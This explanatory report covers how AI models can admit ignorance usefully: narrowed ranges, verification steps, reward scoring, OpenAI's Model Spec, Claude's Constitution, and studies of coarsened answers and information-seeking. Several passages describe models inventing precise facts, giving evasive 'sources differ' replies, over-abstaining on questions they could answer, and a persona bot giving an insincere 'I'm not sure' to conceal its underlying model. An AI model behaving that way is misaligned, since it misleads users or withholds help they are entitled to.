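# What a Helpful Admission of Ignorance Should Contain

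## What is a helpful admission of ignorance?

A helpful admission of ignorance is a reply in which an AI model tells the user that it cannot answer a question but still gives them something useful, such as a narrower range of possible answers, a place to look, or a description of the evidence that would settle the question. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so a user cannot tell from the writing whether a date is wrong. An honest model therefore has to say when it does not know.

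This report covers honest admissions of ignorance. It does not cover refusals such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the model may well have that information and developers want it to refuse for other reasons.

Suppose a user asks when a small concrete road bridge in a rural county opened. It opened in 1927, but the model never picked up the date. It could reply in any of these ways:

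- "The bridge opened on 14 June 1931."
- "I don't know."
- "Sources differ on when the bridge opened."
- "I don't know the year. It probably opened between 1920 and 1938: the county built hardly any concrete arches before 1920, and a report on the 1938 flood mentions the bridge. The county highway department keeps a bridge register that should list a year. Registers sometimes give the year of a rebuilding instead, so if the exact date matters, look for a newspaper report of the opening. That would settle it."

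The invented date does the most harm, because the user has no reason to doubt it and may put it on a plaque. "I don't know" is an abstention, which means the model declines to answer because it does not know the answer or cannot determine it. An abstention that adds nothing else is a bare abstention, which misleads nobody but leaves the user about where they started.

The remark that sources differ is an evasive answer, a reply that avoids commitment when the model could offer something useful. Here the model had the flood report but left it out. The remark is also a factual claim, and quite possibly a false one, because the model may never have encountered two sources that disagree about this bridge, or any source that dates it.

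The long reply is a useful admission, which is an abstention or partial answer that leaves the asker closer to the answer than a bare abstention would. A partial answer rules out some possible answers without picking one, as "between 1920 and 1938" does by leaving 19 candidate years. Its granularity, or how fine or coarse it is, falls between a year and a century. The advice to consult the register is a verification step, a concrete action, source or tool by which the asker can find or check the answer. The newspaper report is settling evidence, information that would determine the answer once the asker had it. The same source can serve as both, but here they are different. The asker can check the register with one phone call, though it may mislead. The newspaper report would settle the question, but finding it may take an afternoon in an archive.

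Two further terms describe a model's record over many questions. Over-abstention is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. For example, a model over-abstains if it replies "I don't know" when it would have answered "1927" nearly every time it tried. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives many ranges like the one above with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the true year.

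### Why the model does not know

What a useful admission should contain depends on why the answer is missing. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, lists several causes of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, matters that nobody can determine, and predictions. A slightly different division is more convenient for questions of fact.

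The model may never have learned the fact, since a date that appears in one county newsletter has little or no effect on a model trained on a large collection of text. But the model has often learned related information, such as the flood report and roughly when counties began using concrete. In this case, a good answer gives a range for the year and a way to check it.

A fact the model learned may be out of date, because its training text ends at some point. A helpful admission then includes the last value the model has, the date of that value, and where to find the current one. OpenAI gives the population of Paraguay as an example. The company approves a reply in which the model searches the web and gives a dated estimate, and marks down one that presents a 2022 census figure as the current population. The census figure would have been a good partial answer if the reply had included its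 year and a warning that it may be out of date.

Sometimes the user leaves out a detail needed to answer the question. If the county has two bridges of the same name, the model can't determine the right year just by knowing more about them. It should either ask which bridge the user means or answer for the likelier one and state the assumption. OpenAI wants the model to weigh the problems a wrong assumption would cause against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it already has reason to think the user follows one of them.

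A question can also rest on a false premise. Perhaps the county abandoned the bridge half-built and it never opened. Giving a range of years would then confirm the user's mistaken belief while sounding modest. It is more useful to say which assumption looks wrong and why. OpenAI's list of causes doesn't include false premises separately, though OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 revision that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

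Finally, perhaps nobody knows the answer. If the county's records burned and no newspaper covered the opening, sending the user to the register wastes a day. It is more useful to explain that the historical record is missing the answer, give the best available estimate, and describe what evidence would settle the question if it ever turned up. Predictions are a special case because only a future event can settle them. For a bridge still under construction, the model can give the planned opening date and the milestones that would show whether the work is on schedule.

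A model cannot always tell these causes apart. "I never learned it" and "nobody knows it" are especially hard to distinguish, because the training text yields no date in either case. Wrongly saying that no record exists is the more harmful mistake, because the user will stop looking even if the register is in a nearby office. A careful reply therefore states the cause only as firmly as the evidence allows.

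### How rewards shape the reply

Whether a model admits ignorance helpfully depends largely on its training. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it learns which words tend to follow which. After "the bridge opened in", a year tends to follow. People seldom write "I don't know" there, so prediction alone favours a plausible year.

Developers then tune the model by reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. The training program takes a prompt and has the model generate several replies, which differ because the program chooses each word partly at random. A grader scores each reply. It may be a person, a program that compares the reply with an answer key, a separate model that predicts how people would rate it, or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring replies more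 likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds over many prompts, the habits carry over to questions outside the training set. When the scores come from people's ratings, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The bridge replies show how much hangs on the scores. Take a ternary reward, a score with three values: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The invented date scores −1. If the grader counts anything short of a year as an abstention, the other three replies all score 0. One common method compares each score with the average of the group, in this case −0.25:

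| Reply | Score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Invented date | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.25 |
| "Sources differ" | 0 | +0.25 |
| Range, register and newspaper report | 0 | +0.25 |

The update correctly makes the invented date less likely. But it raises the probability of the other three replies by the same amount, so it reinforces mentioning the register no more than making a vague remark about sources. In practice the long reply may even do worse. Unlike "I don't know", it contains several claims, and a strict grader who finds one of them false can score the whole reply as wrong.

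Scoring affects whether a model guesses or admits ignorance. Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess can gain points but can't lose any. Training can also make models too reluctant to answer, and researchers complained early on about assistants that avoided questions they could have helped with.

### What developers ask for

The model drifts towards whatever the grader prefers, so the instructions developers give graders matter a good deal. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), OpenAI planned to use the Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. The document remains a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its released models do not yet fully match it.

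Under that version, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This matters more when the model is less certain or a wrong answer could do more harm. The model should first try to resolve the uncertainty by reasoning or by using tools such as web search, which leaves far fewer cases where it needs to admit ignorance. For example, a model with a search engine can look up Paraguay's population instead of admitting that its figure is out of date. It would still need to admit ignorance on questions like the one about the bridge, because the answer is in a paper register.

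OpenAI then ranks five outcomes from best to worst. Set beside them, the possible replies about the bridge fall out as follows:

| OpenAI's ranking, October 2025 | Replies about the bridge |
|---|---|
| 1. Confident right answer | "It opened in 1927." |
| 2. Hedged right answer | "I think it opened in 1927." |
| 3. No answer | "I don't know"; "Sources differ"; the range with the register and the newspaper report |
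| 4. Hedged wrong answer | "I think it opened in 1931." |
| 5. Confident wrong answer | "The bridge opened on 14 June 1931." |

The order is sensible, because a hedge makes a right answer less useful and a wrong one less harmful, and no answer is better than a wrong one. But the ranking puts three very different replies in the same "no answer" category. A generous grader might move the range up to second place as a hedged right answer, since 1927 lies between 1920 and 1938. However, "some time in the last two hundred years" is also right, and the ranking can't distinguish it from the narrower range because it sorts answers by truth and confidence, not by how much they tell the user. It also doesn't specify how much better each place is than the next, so it can't be used to determine how sure a model must be before a hedged guess is better than no answer.

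OpenAI's worked examples are more fine-grained than its ranking. In one, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved reply admits that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. OpenAI marks as violations both a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen and the flat statement "I can't answer that," even though its ranking would put the flat statement well above the guess. The flat statement differs from the approved reply only in not giving the user a next step.

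In another example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the string "gremlin". MD5 converts any text into a fixed-length string of letters and digits. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials, but it is unlikely to have memorised this one. The approved reply is "I'm not sure", followed by a recommendation to use the md5 command available on MacOS and Linux. Giving the hash of "hello" instead is a violation, and giving it without a hedge is worse. A range doesn't help here because a hash with one wrong character is useless, so the reply's usefulness depends entirely on the verification step.

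The third example is the question of why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. OpenAI approves a reply that passes on what reports suggest, adds another possible reason, and notes that neither company has officially confirmed anything. It rejects a reply that states one motive as fact, and another that says only that the matter is hard to say and all speculation, although that reply may contain nothing false. This last reply is the one most like "Sources differ on when the bridge opened", because the model expressed doubt without passing on the reports it had.

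A fourth example, about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, allows partial answers. OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects the falsely precise 127, and it allows ranges for uncertain quantities in general. For other questions, it suggests "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess and "I think" when it has a shaky one. It suggests no wording for a model that has narrowed the answer to two people and is certain it isn't a third. The model should also avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, which makes its calibration harder for a user to check because "probably" covers a wide range of probabilities.

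For a difficult competition problem in mathematics, the reply "This question is too hard for me" is a violation. A reply that describes the approaches tried, admits failure and offers to continue has only "minor issues", and so does a flawed solution that states which assumption is uncertain. A grader would learn to prefer informative admissions from these examples, but not from the ranking alone.

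This guidance has two limits. First, when a program will read the output, OpenAI wants exactly the requested format and no clarifying questions. A database field for the opening year has no room for a range, a register and a newspaper report, unless the developer adds space for them. Second, some admissions of ignorance are insincere. A developer may instruct a bot called Fred to conceal that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as Fred's answer to a user who asks, and that answer looks the same to the user as a sincere one.

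The ranking and the examples should be dated October 2025, because OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. The August 2026 revision that dealt with false premises also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. The October revision also retired much of the detailed style guidance.

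Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This criticism applies to some extent to the older examples too. Asking for the name on a pill bottle, for instance, has no downside and cannot be wrong. Guidance would be more useful for answers that can be wrong, such as a range of years based on one flood report and a hunch about concrete.

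*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. They also ask it to generally avoid being deliberately vague, and note that a model can explicitly decline to answer without being vague.

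In the bridge example, the norm against vagueness rules out "Sources differ" but allows "I don't know", and calibration rules out inventing a date. Neither requires the model to mention the flood report or the register, because a model that replied "I don't know" to every question it was unsure of could be perfectly calibrated and never vague. The reason to add more is another norm in the constitution, that Claude should by default share relevant information. That norm doesn't specify which information is relevant enough to include, or how useful a 19-year range is to someone who wanted a single year.

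## How much is a narrowed-down answer worth?

A narrowed-down answer is useful if it is true and rules out possibilities the asker still considered open. A model should give the most specific answer it can support, because a vaguer one withholds what it knows and a more specific one requires making things up.

### Finding the finest answer a model can support

One way to find a narrowed-down answer is to ask the model the same question many times. Because the model picks each word partly at random, its replies vary in the parts where it is unsure and stay the same elsewhere. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the birthday of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three have the right year but the wrong day and month, since Bils was born on 1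 December 1958.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a number of replies to the question.
2. Work out what each reply implies at coarser levels. For example, 22 March 1958 implies March 1958, 1958, the 1950s and the twentieth century.
3. Start at the finest level and move to coarser ones until enough replies agree.
4. State the shared value, or say "I don't know" if the replies agree at no level.

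Yona and colleagues called their version Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG. They give the sampled replies to a language model and ask it for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. This works even without predefined levels of specificity. If the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the combined answer is Germany.

Most tests would give DRAG no credit for this, because they store one reference answer and mark "1958" wrong if the reference is a full date. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA, a set of 12,452 questions with several correct answers each, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply is accurate if it matches any of these answers, but less specific answers get lower informativeness scores.

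The tests used PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old. Its medium-sized version got half the questions wrong when it answered in the usual way. Prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut errors to between 35% and 37%, but the model then abstained on up to 20% of questions. With DRAG, errors fell about as much, but the model abstained on only 7%, and the share of coarse correct answers rose from 5% to 20%. So in many cases where the model had said only "I don't know," it could have told the asker something.

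Yona and colleagues also warned that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model might answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. That may well be right, but the person asking could have made the same guess.

The idea is older than GRANOLA. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), which lets an image classifier answer "dog" when it can't identify the breed, credits an earlier algorithm, DARTS, with trading accuracy against specificity.

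### Putting a number on a coarse answer

In GRANOLA, the tester chooses how fast informativeness shrinks, so the value of a year compared with a day is somewhat arbitrary. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, instead calculate it from how much uncertainty the answer removes:

gain = log(prior uncertainty ÷ remaining uncertainty) ÷ log(prior uncertainty ÷ finest uncertainty)

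For dates, they assume that the asker starts with a window of 1,000 years and that the finest possible answer is a day. A correct year narrows the window by a factor of 1,000, and a correct day narrows it by a factor of 365,000. The gain for a year is therefore log 1,000 ÷ log 365,000, or about 0.54. Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold narrowing adds the same amount, about 0.18.

A correct answer scores its gain, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 at any level. An answer with gain G that is right with probability p therefore has an expected score of p(1 + G) − 1. It beats "I don't know" if p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + G). The last column below shows this threshold.

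| Answer | Time left open | Gain if correct | Probability needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 years | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Decade | 10 years | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Year | 1 year | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Month | 1/12 year | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Day | 1/365 year | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model is certain of the year, and its best guess at the day has probability p of being right. Answering with the year scores 0.54. Answering with the day scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, which averages 2p − 1, so the model should give the day only if p is above about 0.77. If the year is also uncertain, the same threshold applies to the probability that the day is right given that the year is right.

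The last column requires more confidence for a century than for a day because a wrong century loses as many points as a wrong day, while a right one gains far fewer. Coarse answers usually meet the higher threshold because they are more likely to be true. Still, the flat penalty is crude. Putting Bils's birth in the eighteenth century would mislead the asker far more than putting it on 15 August 1958, yet both score −1. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty doesn't account for such differences.

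Their scoring also has no level for a range such as "between 1920 and 1938", the partial answer about the county bridge, but the formula extends to it easily. Narrowing 1,000 years to 19 gives a gain of 0.31. But a 1,000-year window is far too wide for a concrete road bridge. If the asker already knows that the bridge is at most 150 years old and wants only the year, the gain is 0.41.

### Training a model to choose the level

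DRAG needs many samples for every question. Ellinger and Groh tested whether a model could learn to give the right level of detail in a single reply. Their main training data covered the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people.

The researchers sampled 20 of the model's replies to each question and picked the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. They then rewrote the model's own replies to state that value and fine-tuned the model on the results. If enough replies were usable but no value was shared by 16, the training answer was "I don't know". In one case, Gemma 4 31B originally said the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April. Its 20 samples agreed only on April 1991, and after training it gave just the month.

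The training answers therefore differed between models. LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest of the four, received 89 exact days and 748 answers of "I don't know". Gemma, the largest, received 1,318 exact days and 105 answers of "I don't know".

Samples can agree on a wrong value. All 20 of Gemma's samples dated Harold Urey's birth to 1898, five years too late, and the trained model repeated the error. Ellinger and Groh accepted this risk because they wanted to teach the model to express information it already had, and they cite evidence that training on new facts can increase fabrication. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) took the opposite approach, training a model on the finer reference answer when it gave a correct coarse one.

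Ellinger and Groh also added 69 to 85 GRANOLA questions per model, on subjects such as who founded a company. These questions tested recognition instead of agreement, so the model had to rate the correct answer above 20 wrong ones at the chosen level and at every coarser level.

They compared the trained models with the originals, with DRAG, and with two prompts, one allowing "I don't know" and one asking for a coarser answer when details were uncertain. A further baseline cut every answer down to a single fixed level, such as the year. They chose that level after seeing which one scored best on the test, so it is a demanding comparison. A trained model that had merely become vaguer across the board would not beat it. The average scores were:

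| Model and question type | Original | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
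| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped the three smaller models, which all began with poor scores on at least one type of question. Ministral gained most over the fixed level on dates, so it had learned to vary its precision. Qwen's leads over DRAG and the fixed level on dates are small enough to be chance. DRAG did better on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 samples per question.

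Gemma would have done better on dates if it had never given an answer more specific than a year. On places, it did best (0.33) when the prompt asked for a less specific answer if details were uncertain. Prompting therefore worked better than training for places, but for dates the trained model scored 0.16, higher than the two prompts at 0.12 and 0.07.

The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored errors as 0 instead of −1, fine-tuning lowered all four models' scores on places and Qwen's score on dates. The training made these models wrong less often, but they also gave fewer correct details. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the asker.

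### Does the habit carry over?

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on GRANOLA questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose from 7% to 38% for LFM, from 12% to 36% for Ministral, from 20% to 53% for Qwen and from 25% to 36% for Gemma.

They also checked whether the models coarsened their answers more often where the original model had been less confident, adding two more question sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. Every model did so on all three sets. As judged by an LLM, the odds of coarsening were between 1.3 and 11 times as high for low-confidence answers as for high-confidence ones.

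The coarseness of free text is hard to measure, so these figures are approximate. Ellinger and Groh also used a second measure, which combines word count with a score from *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) that estimates granularity without a fixed hierarchy of answers. Where people could say which of two answers was finer, or that they were equal, the LLM judge agreed with them 75% of the time and the combined measure 70%.

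Training raised Gemma's accuracy but also made wrong answers much more common. On the GRANOLA questions, its abstentions fell from about half to 3%, while its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. Ellinger and Groh compared the old and new answers, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. The original Gemma won 47% of these comparisons and the trained one 14%. In 916 of the original's 1,103 wins, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

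Ellinger and Groh suggest that the threshold of 16 out of 20, which they used for every model, may have made Gemma answer too readily. They did not test this by retraining it with another threshold. The mix of training answers is another plausible cause. "I don't know" made up about 2% of Gemma's training answers, against 21% of LFM's, because Gemma's samples seldom disagreed about famous people. Gemma was therefore trained on few examples of abstaining before it was asked about obscure record labels.

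### Candidate lists and conformal sets

Sometimes the remaining possibilities share no useful description. If a model has narrowed the painter of a portrait to one Dutchman and one Spaniard, naming both is better than answering "a European", which leaves out most of the information it has. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to list several possible answers in one reply, ideally with a confidence for each. Some multiple-choice exams give credit for similar partial knowledge by letting test-takers cross out wrong options.

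A list or range has to be wide enough to contain the truth, but models tend to make theirs too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the true number 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time.

Conformal prediction sets the width from the model's past errors instead. Suppose a tester knows the opening years of 99 bridges and has the model guess each one. If the 90th smallest error is 12 years, the tester adds 12 years on either side of each new guess. For bridges of the same kind, at least 90% of these ranges will contain the true year on average. A guess of 1931 becomes "between 1919 and 1943", which does contain 1927. The method also works for a bad model, but the ranges are wider. With a conformal adjustment, Epstein and colleagues raised the share of ranges containing the truth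 to 99%.

With a fixed set of options, the tester measures how far down the model's ranking the correct option tends to be, and keeps that much of the ranking for new questions. The resulting sets can include the correct option as often as intended and still rule out few options. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), sets meant to include the correct option 90% of the time did so almost exactly. But on average they held between 63% and 89% of all the options, depending on the model and language. Keeping a random 90% of the options would also have met the target. For Jais, an Arabic-English model, 67% of the sets for Arabic questions contained every option, so they were no more informative than "I don't know".

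The 90% target is also an average over all questions, so it can be wrong for a particular kind of set. When Qwen narrowed an Arabic question to one option, that option was right at most 78% of the time, so a user who expected it to be right 90% of the time would trust it too much.

A further problem with open questions is that a set of sampled answers can't contain an answer the model never produced. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers to each question from three models. On SimpleQA, the correct answer was among them for 21% to 37% of the test questions, depending on the model, so no way of choosing from those samples could reach a 90% target. A larger model with 32 billion parameters did no better than 37%.

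*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) deals with this limit by promising a rate only if the user accepts a certain minimum risk of error. Azizi also tested a detector that adds a warning when the truth is probably missing from the set. It added the warning to 46% of sets, and the truth was missing from 57% of those. A model that lists two painters should likewise say whether it has ruled out a third.

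Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turn such a set into a single, vaguer statement. They sample 100 answers, start with the most common one, and add others in order of their similarity to it. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a set of neighbouring years is easier to describe in a phrase. A language model then writes a claim for each set that covers the answers in it, and they use a calibration test to find how wide the sets must be for the claims to reach a chosen accuracy.

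### Coarsening single claims in a longer text

One doubtful date is a poor reason to withhold a biography that may contain dozens of other facts. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) adjust each claim separately. The model writes a text, splits it into claims and gives a confidence level for each. For every doubtful claim, it writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. It then reassembles the text.

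To measure how much information remains, they count how many people a claim could describe. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. The calculation is the same as Ellinger and Groh's, with everyone in the database as the starting point and a single person as the most specific answer.

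Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and general factual questions. Coarsening produced a lower error rate than deleting doubtful claims. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, its error rate was 21% lower on the biographies and 13% lower on the general questions. Coarsening also beat DRAG, whose error rate on the biographies was 16 percentage points higher at the same amount of information.

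In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with a stronger model. They took 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4 and kept, coarsened or omitted each one. A supported claim scored 1 in its original form and 0.6 in a coarser one, an omission scored 0, and an unsupported claim scored −1. The unedited texts averaged 0.846. Coarsening some claims and omitting others raised the average to 0.913, but omitting alone raised it to 0.902. Withholding whole answers lowered it to 0.607.

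Coarsening added little because it was seldom needed. The evidence already supported 92% of the original claims, and judging by the published totals, the method coarsened only about 260 claims, or 2%. The flat 0.6 is also high for very vague rewrites, since it is the same whether a rewrite drops only the day from a date or nearly all of a claim's content.

### True but useless answers

One objection to all these methods is that a model can always be right by saying almost nothing. When asked for high confidence, Jiang and colleagues' trained model replaced a man's date of birth with the claim that his birthday was not typical. Another model, which they prompted but did not train, tended to replace names with "someone".

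Ellinger and Groh tested this on their GRANOLA questions. They wrote one empty answer for each type of question, such as "was written by an author", and counted it as correct. These answers won more comparisons than they lost against every model, trained or not, because they were never wrong. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points, but the share of its answers that were both correct and more specific than the empty one rose by only about 13. Much of the rest of the gain came from answers no more informative than "an author".

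The gain formula can handle this case if the starting point is what the asker already knows. Someone who asks who wrote a book already knows an author did, so "an author" removes no uncertainty and scores 0. Yona and colleagues used a similar test when they checked GRANOLA by hand. They called an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. About 6% of the examples they checked failed, including one that listed "a music label" as the answer to a question about a singer's label.

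Answers that do rule something out are harder to judge, because their value depends on what the asker wants to do. If the county protects bridges that opened before 1940, "between 1920 and 1938" is as good as the exact day. If the cut-off is 1930, the same range doesn't settle whether the bridge is protected. Someone writing a plaque needs at least the year. The formula gives the range the same score in every case because it measures only the range's width.

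People adjust for this in ordinary conversation. *Conversational pragmatics*, an article on how people report memories, cites an experiment in which participants retold a story in more or less detail depending on whether the audience was their peers, the public or "Martians". A model often has less information about its audience, since people who ask a one-line question about a bridge seldom mention a plaque.

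When the model doesn't know what the answer is for, it can give the most precise answer it can support and say which detail is missing. Someone who needs only the year can use "He was born in 1958, but I'm not sure of the day", and someone who needs the full date can see that it's incomplete. This wording is also clearer than "probably 15 August 1958", which leaves open whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year, as Ellinger and Groh point out for a similar phrase.

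## Can a model say what evidence would settle the question?

A model can give a narrowed answer by reporting what it knows. To say what would settle the question, it also has to work out what it doesn't know, which is harder. Models usually notice a gap when told to look for one, but they underestimate how much is missing and often ask for the wrong thing. They do much better once someone has pointed out the gap.

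### What it takes to settle a question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) describes missing information with constraint problems, which have variables, rules that connect them, some known values, and a target variable that the asker wants to know. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has left. The rule is that the eggs left equal the eggs she started with minus the eggs she ate. The asker knows only that she ate one, so the target could be almost any number until the asker learns how many she started with.

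A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turn out to be. The definition covers every possible outcome because nobody knows the values in advance. A smallest sufficient set has the fewest variables of any sufficient set, and a problem can have more than one. Evidence settles the question if it reveals the values of all the variables in a sufficient set.

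Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend this to problems that lack several facts at once, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient set. In one example, an animal can swim, and it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The asker can find out whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers.

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Fewest answers that identify it |
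|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Depends on the species | No | 1 (gills) |
| Dolphin | No | No | No | 2 (gills, eggs) |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | 1 (feathers) |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No | 3 |

No two of the questions separate all four animals. Without the question about feathers, for instance, a penguin can't be told apart from a turtle. So k is 3, but some answers end the search early. Someone who asks about gills, eggs and feathers in that order identifies a shark after one answer and a penguin only after three.

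Huang and colleagues give three answers as the minimum for identifying the penguin. By their formal definition the minimum is one, because no other animal on the list has feathers. The turtle is the animal that needs all three, because each answer rules out only one other animal.

A model that doesn't know which animal it is can't promise that one fact will identify it. It can say, "If it has gills, it's a shark. If not, I'd also need to know whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers." The asker then knows the most they might have to find out and when they can stop.

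Evidence settles a question only if the assumptions connecting it to the answer are correct. A newspaper report of the county bridge's opening, for example, settles the date only if the date it gives is correct. A model should mention such an assumption when it has reason to doubt it.

### When one fact is missing

Every incomplete problem in QuestBench lacks exactly one fact. The model gets the problem and a list of possible questions, and must pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable. The problems include logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, planning tasks about stacking blocks, and school mathematics written in words or as equations.

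Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The best scores were 99% on equations and 94% on word problems, but only 50% on logic and 47% on planning. The mathematics problems were much smaller, averaging about four variables, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems. An ordinary search program that looked ten steps deep picked a right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems, so the models' low scores there were not due to unsolvable problems.

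Solving a problem and knowing what it lacks turned out to be different skills. GPT-4o could solve at least one completed version of every logic puzzle, yet it picked the right question for only 27% of them. The first result may overstate its ability to solve them, because the answers are true or false and a puzzle could have several completed versions, so a model could get one right by luck. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, solved at least one version of 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles. Huang and colleagues later found stronger evidence that the skills differ when models answered their logic puzzles correctly after being given all the missing facts.

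The planning problems showed a further weakness. The models tended not to choose "not sure" even when the list included it.

### When several facts are missing

Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In biology, the model predicts how a network of genes will settle and can ask whether particular genes start on or off. The medical problems follow diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines and textbooks, and the general knowledge problems are games of 20 Questions.

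In the first of the researchers' three tests, models had to say how many facts a logic puzzle lacked. They called an incomplete puzzle complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time on average. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, although the answer options left equal room for error in both directions.

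In the second test, the models had to name the missing facts. No model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to name helped only a little.

In the third test, the model asked for one fact at a time and answered when it judged it had enough. Huang and colleagues recorded separately whether those facts were enough to determine the answer and whether the model answered correctly. These results can differ a lot. On MediQ, an older medical test, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters chose the right answer in about 60% to 70% of cases without seeing the missing information.

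The table shows how often some of the models collected enough information. For gene problems, it includes only those in which the model had to identify the network's final state.

| Model | Logic, 1 fact missing | Logic, 3 missing | Genes, 1 missing | Genes, 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 96% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 86% | 86% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 98% | 90% | 73% | 16% |
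| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 41% | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 38% | 99% | 91% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models often stop asking too early. On the logic puzzles with three facts missing, for example, Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8 questions on average and had enough information in 41% of runs. It answered correctly in 68%, close to the 70% or so it would have reached by flipping a coin in the other runs. The prompt had told the models that the initial facts were insufficient and not to guess, so Gemini's problem was not a failure to notice a gap.

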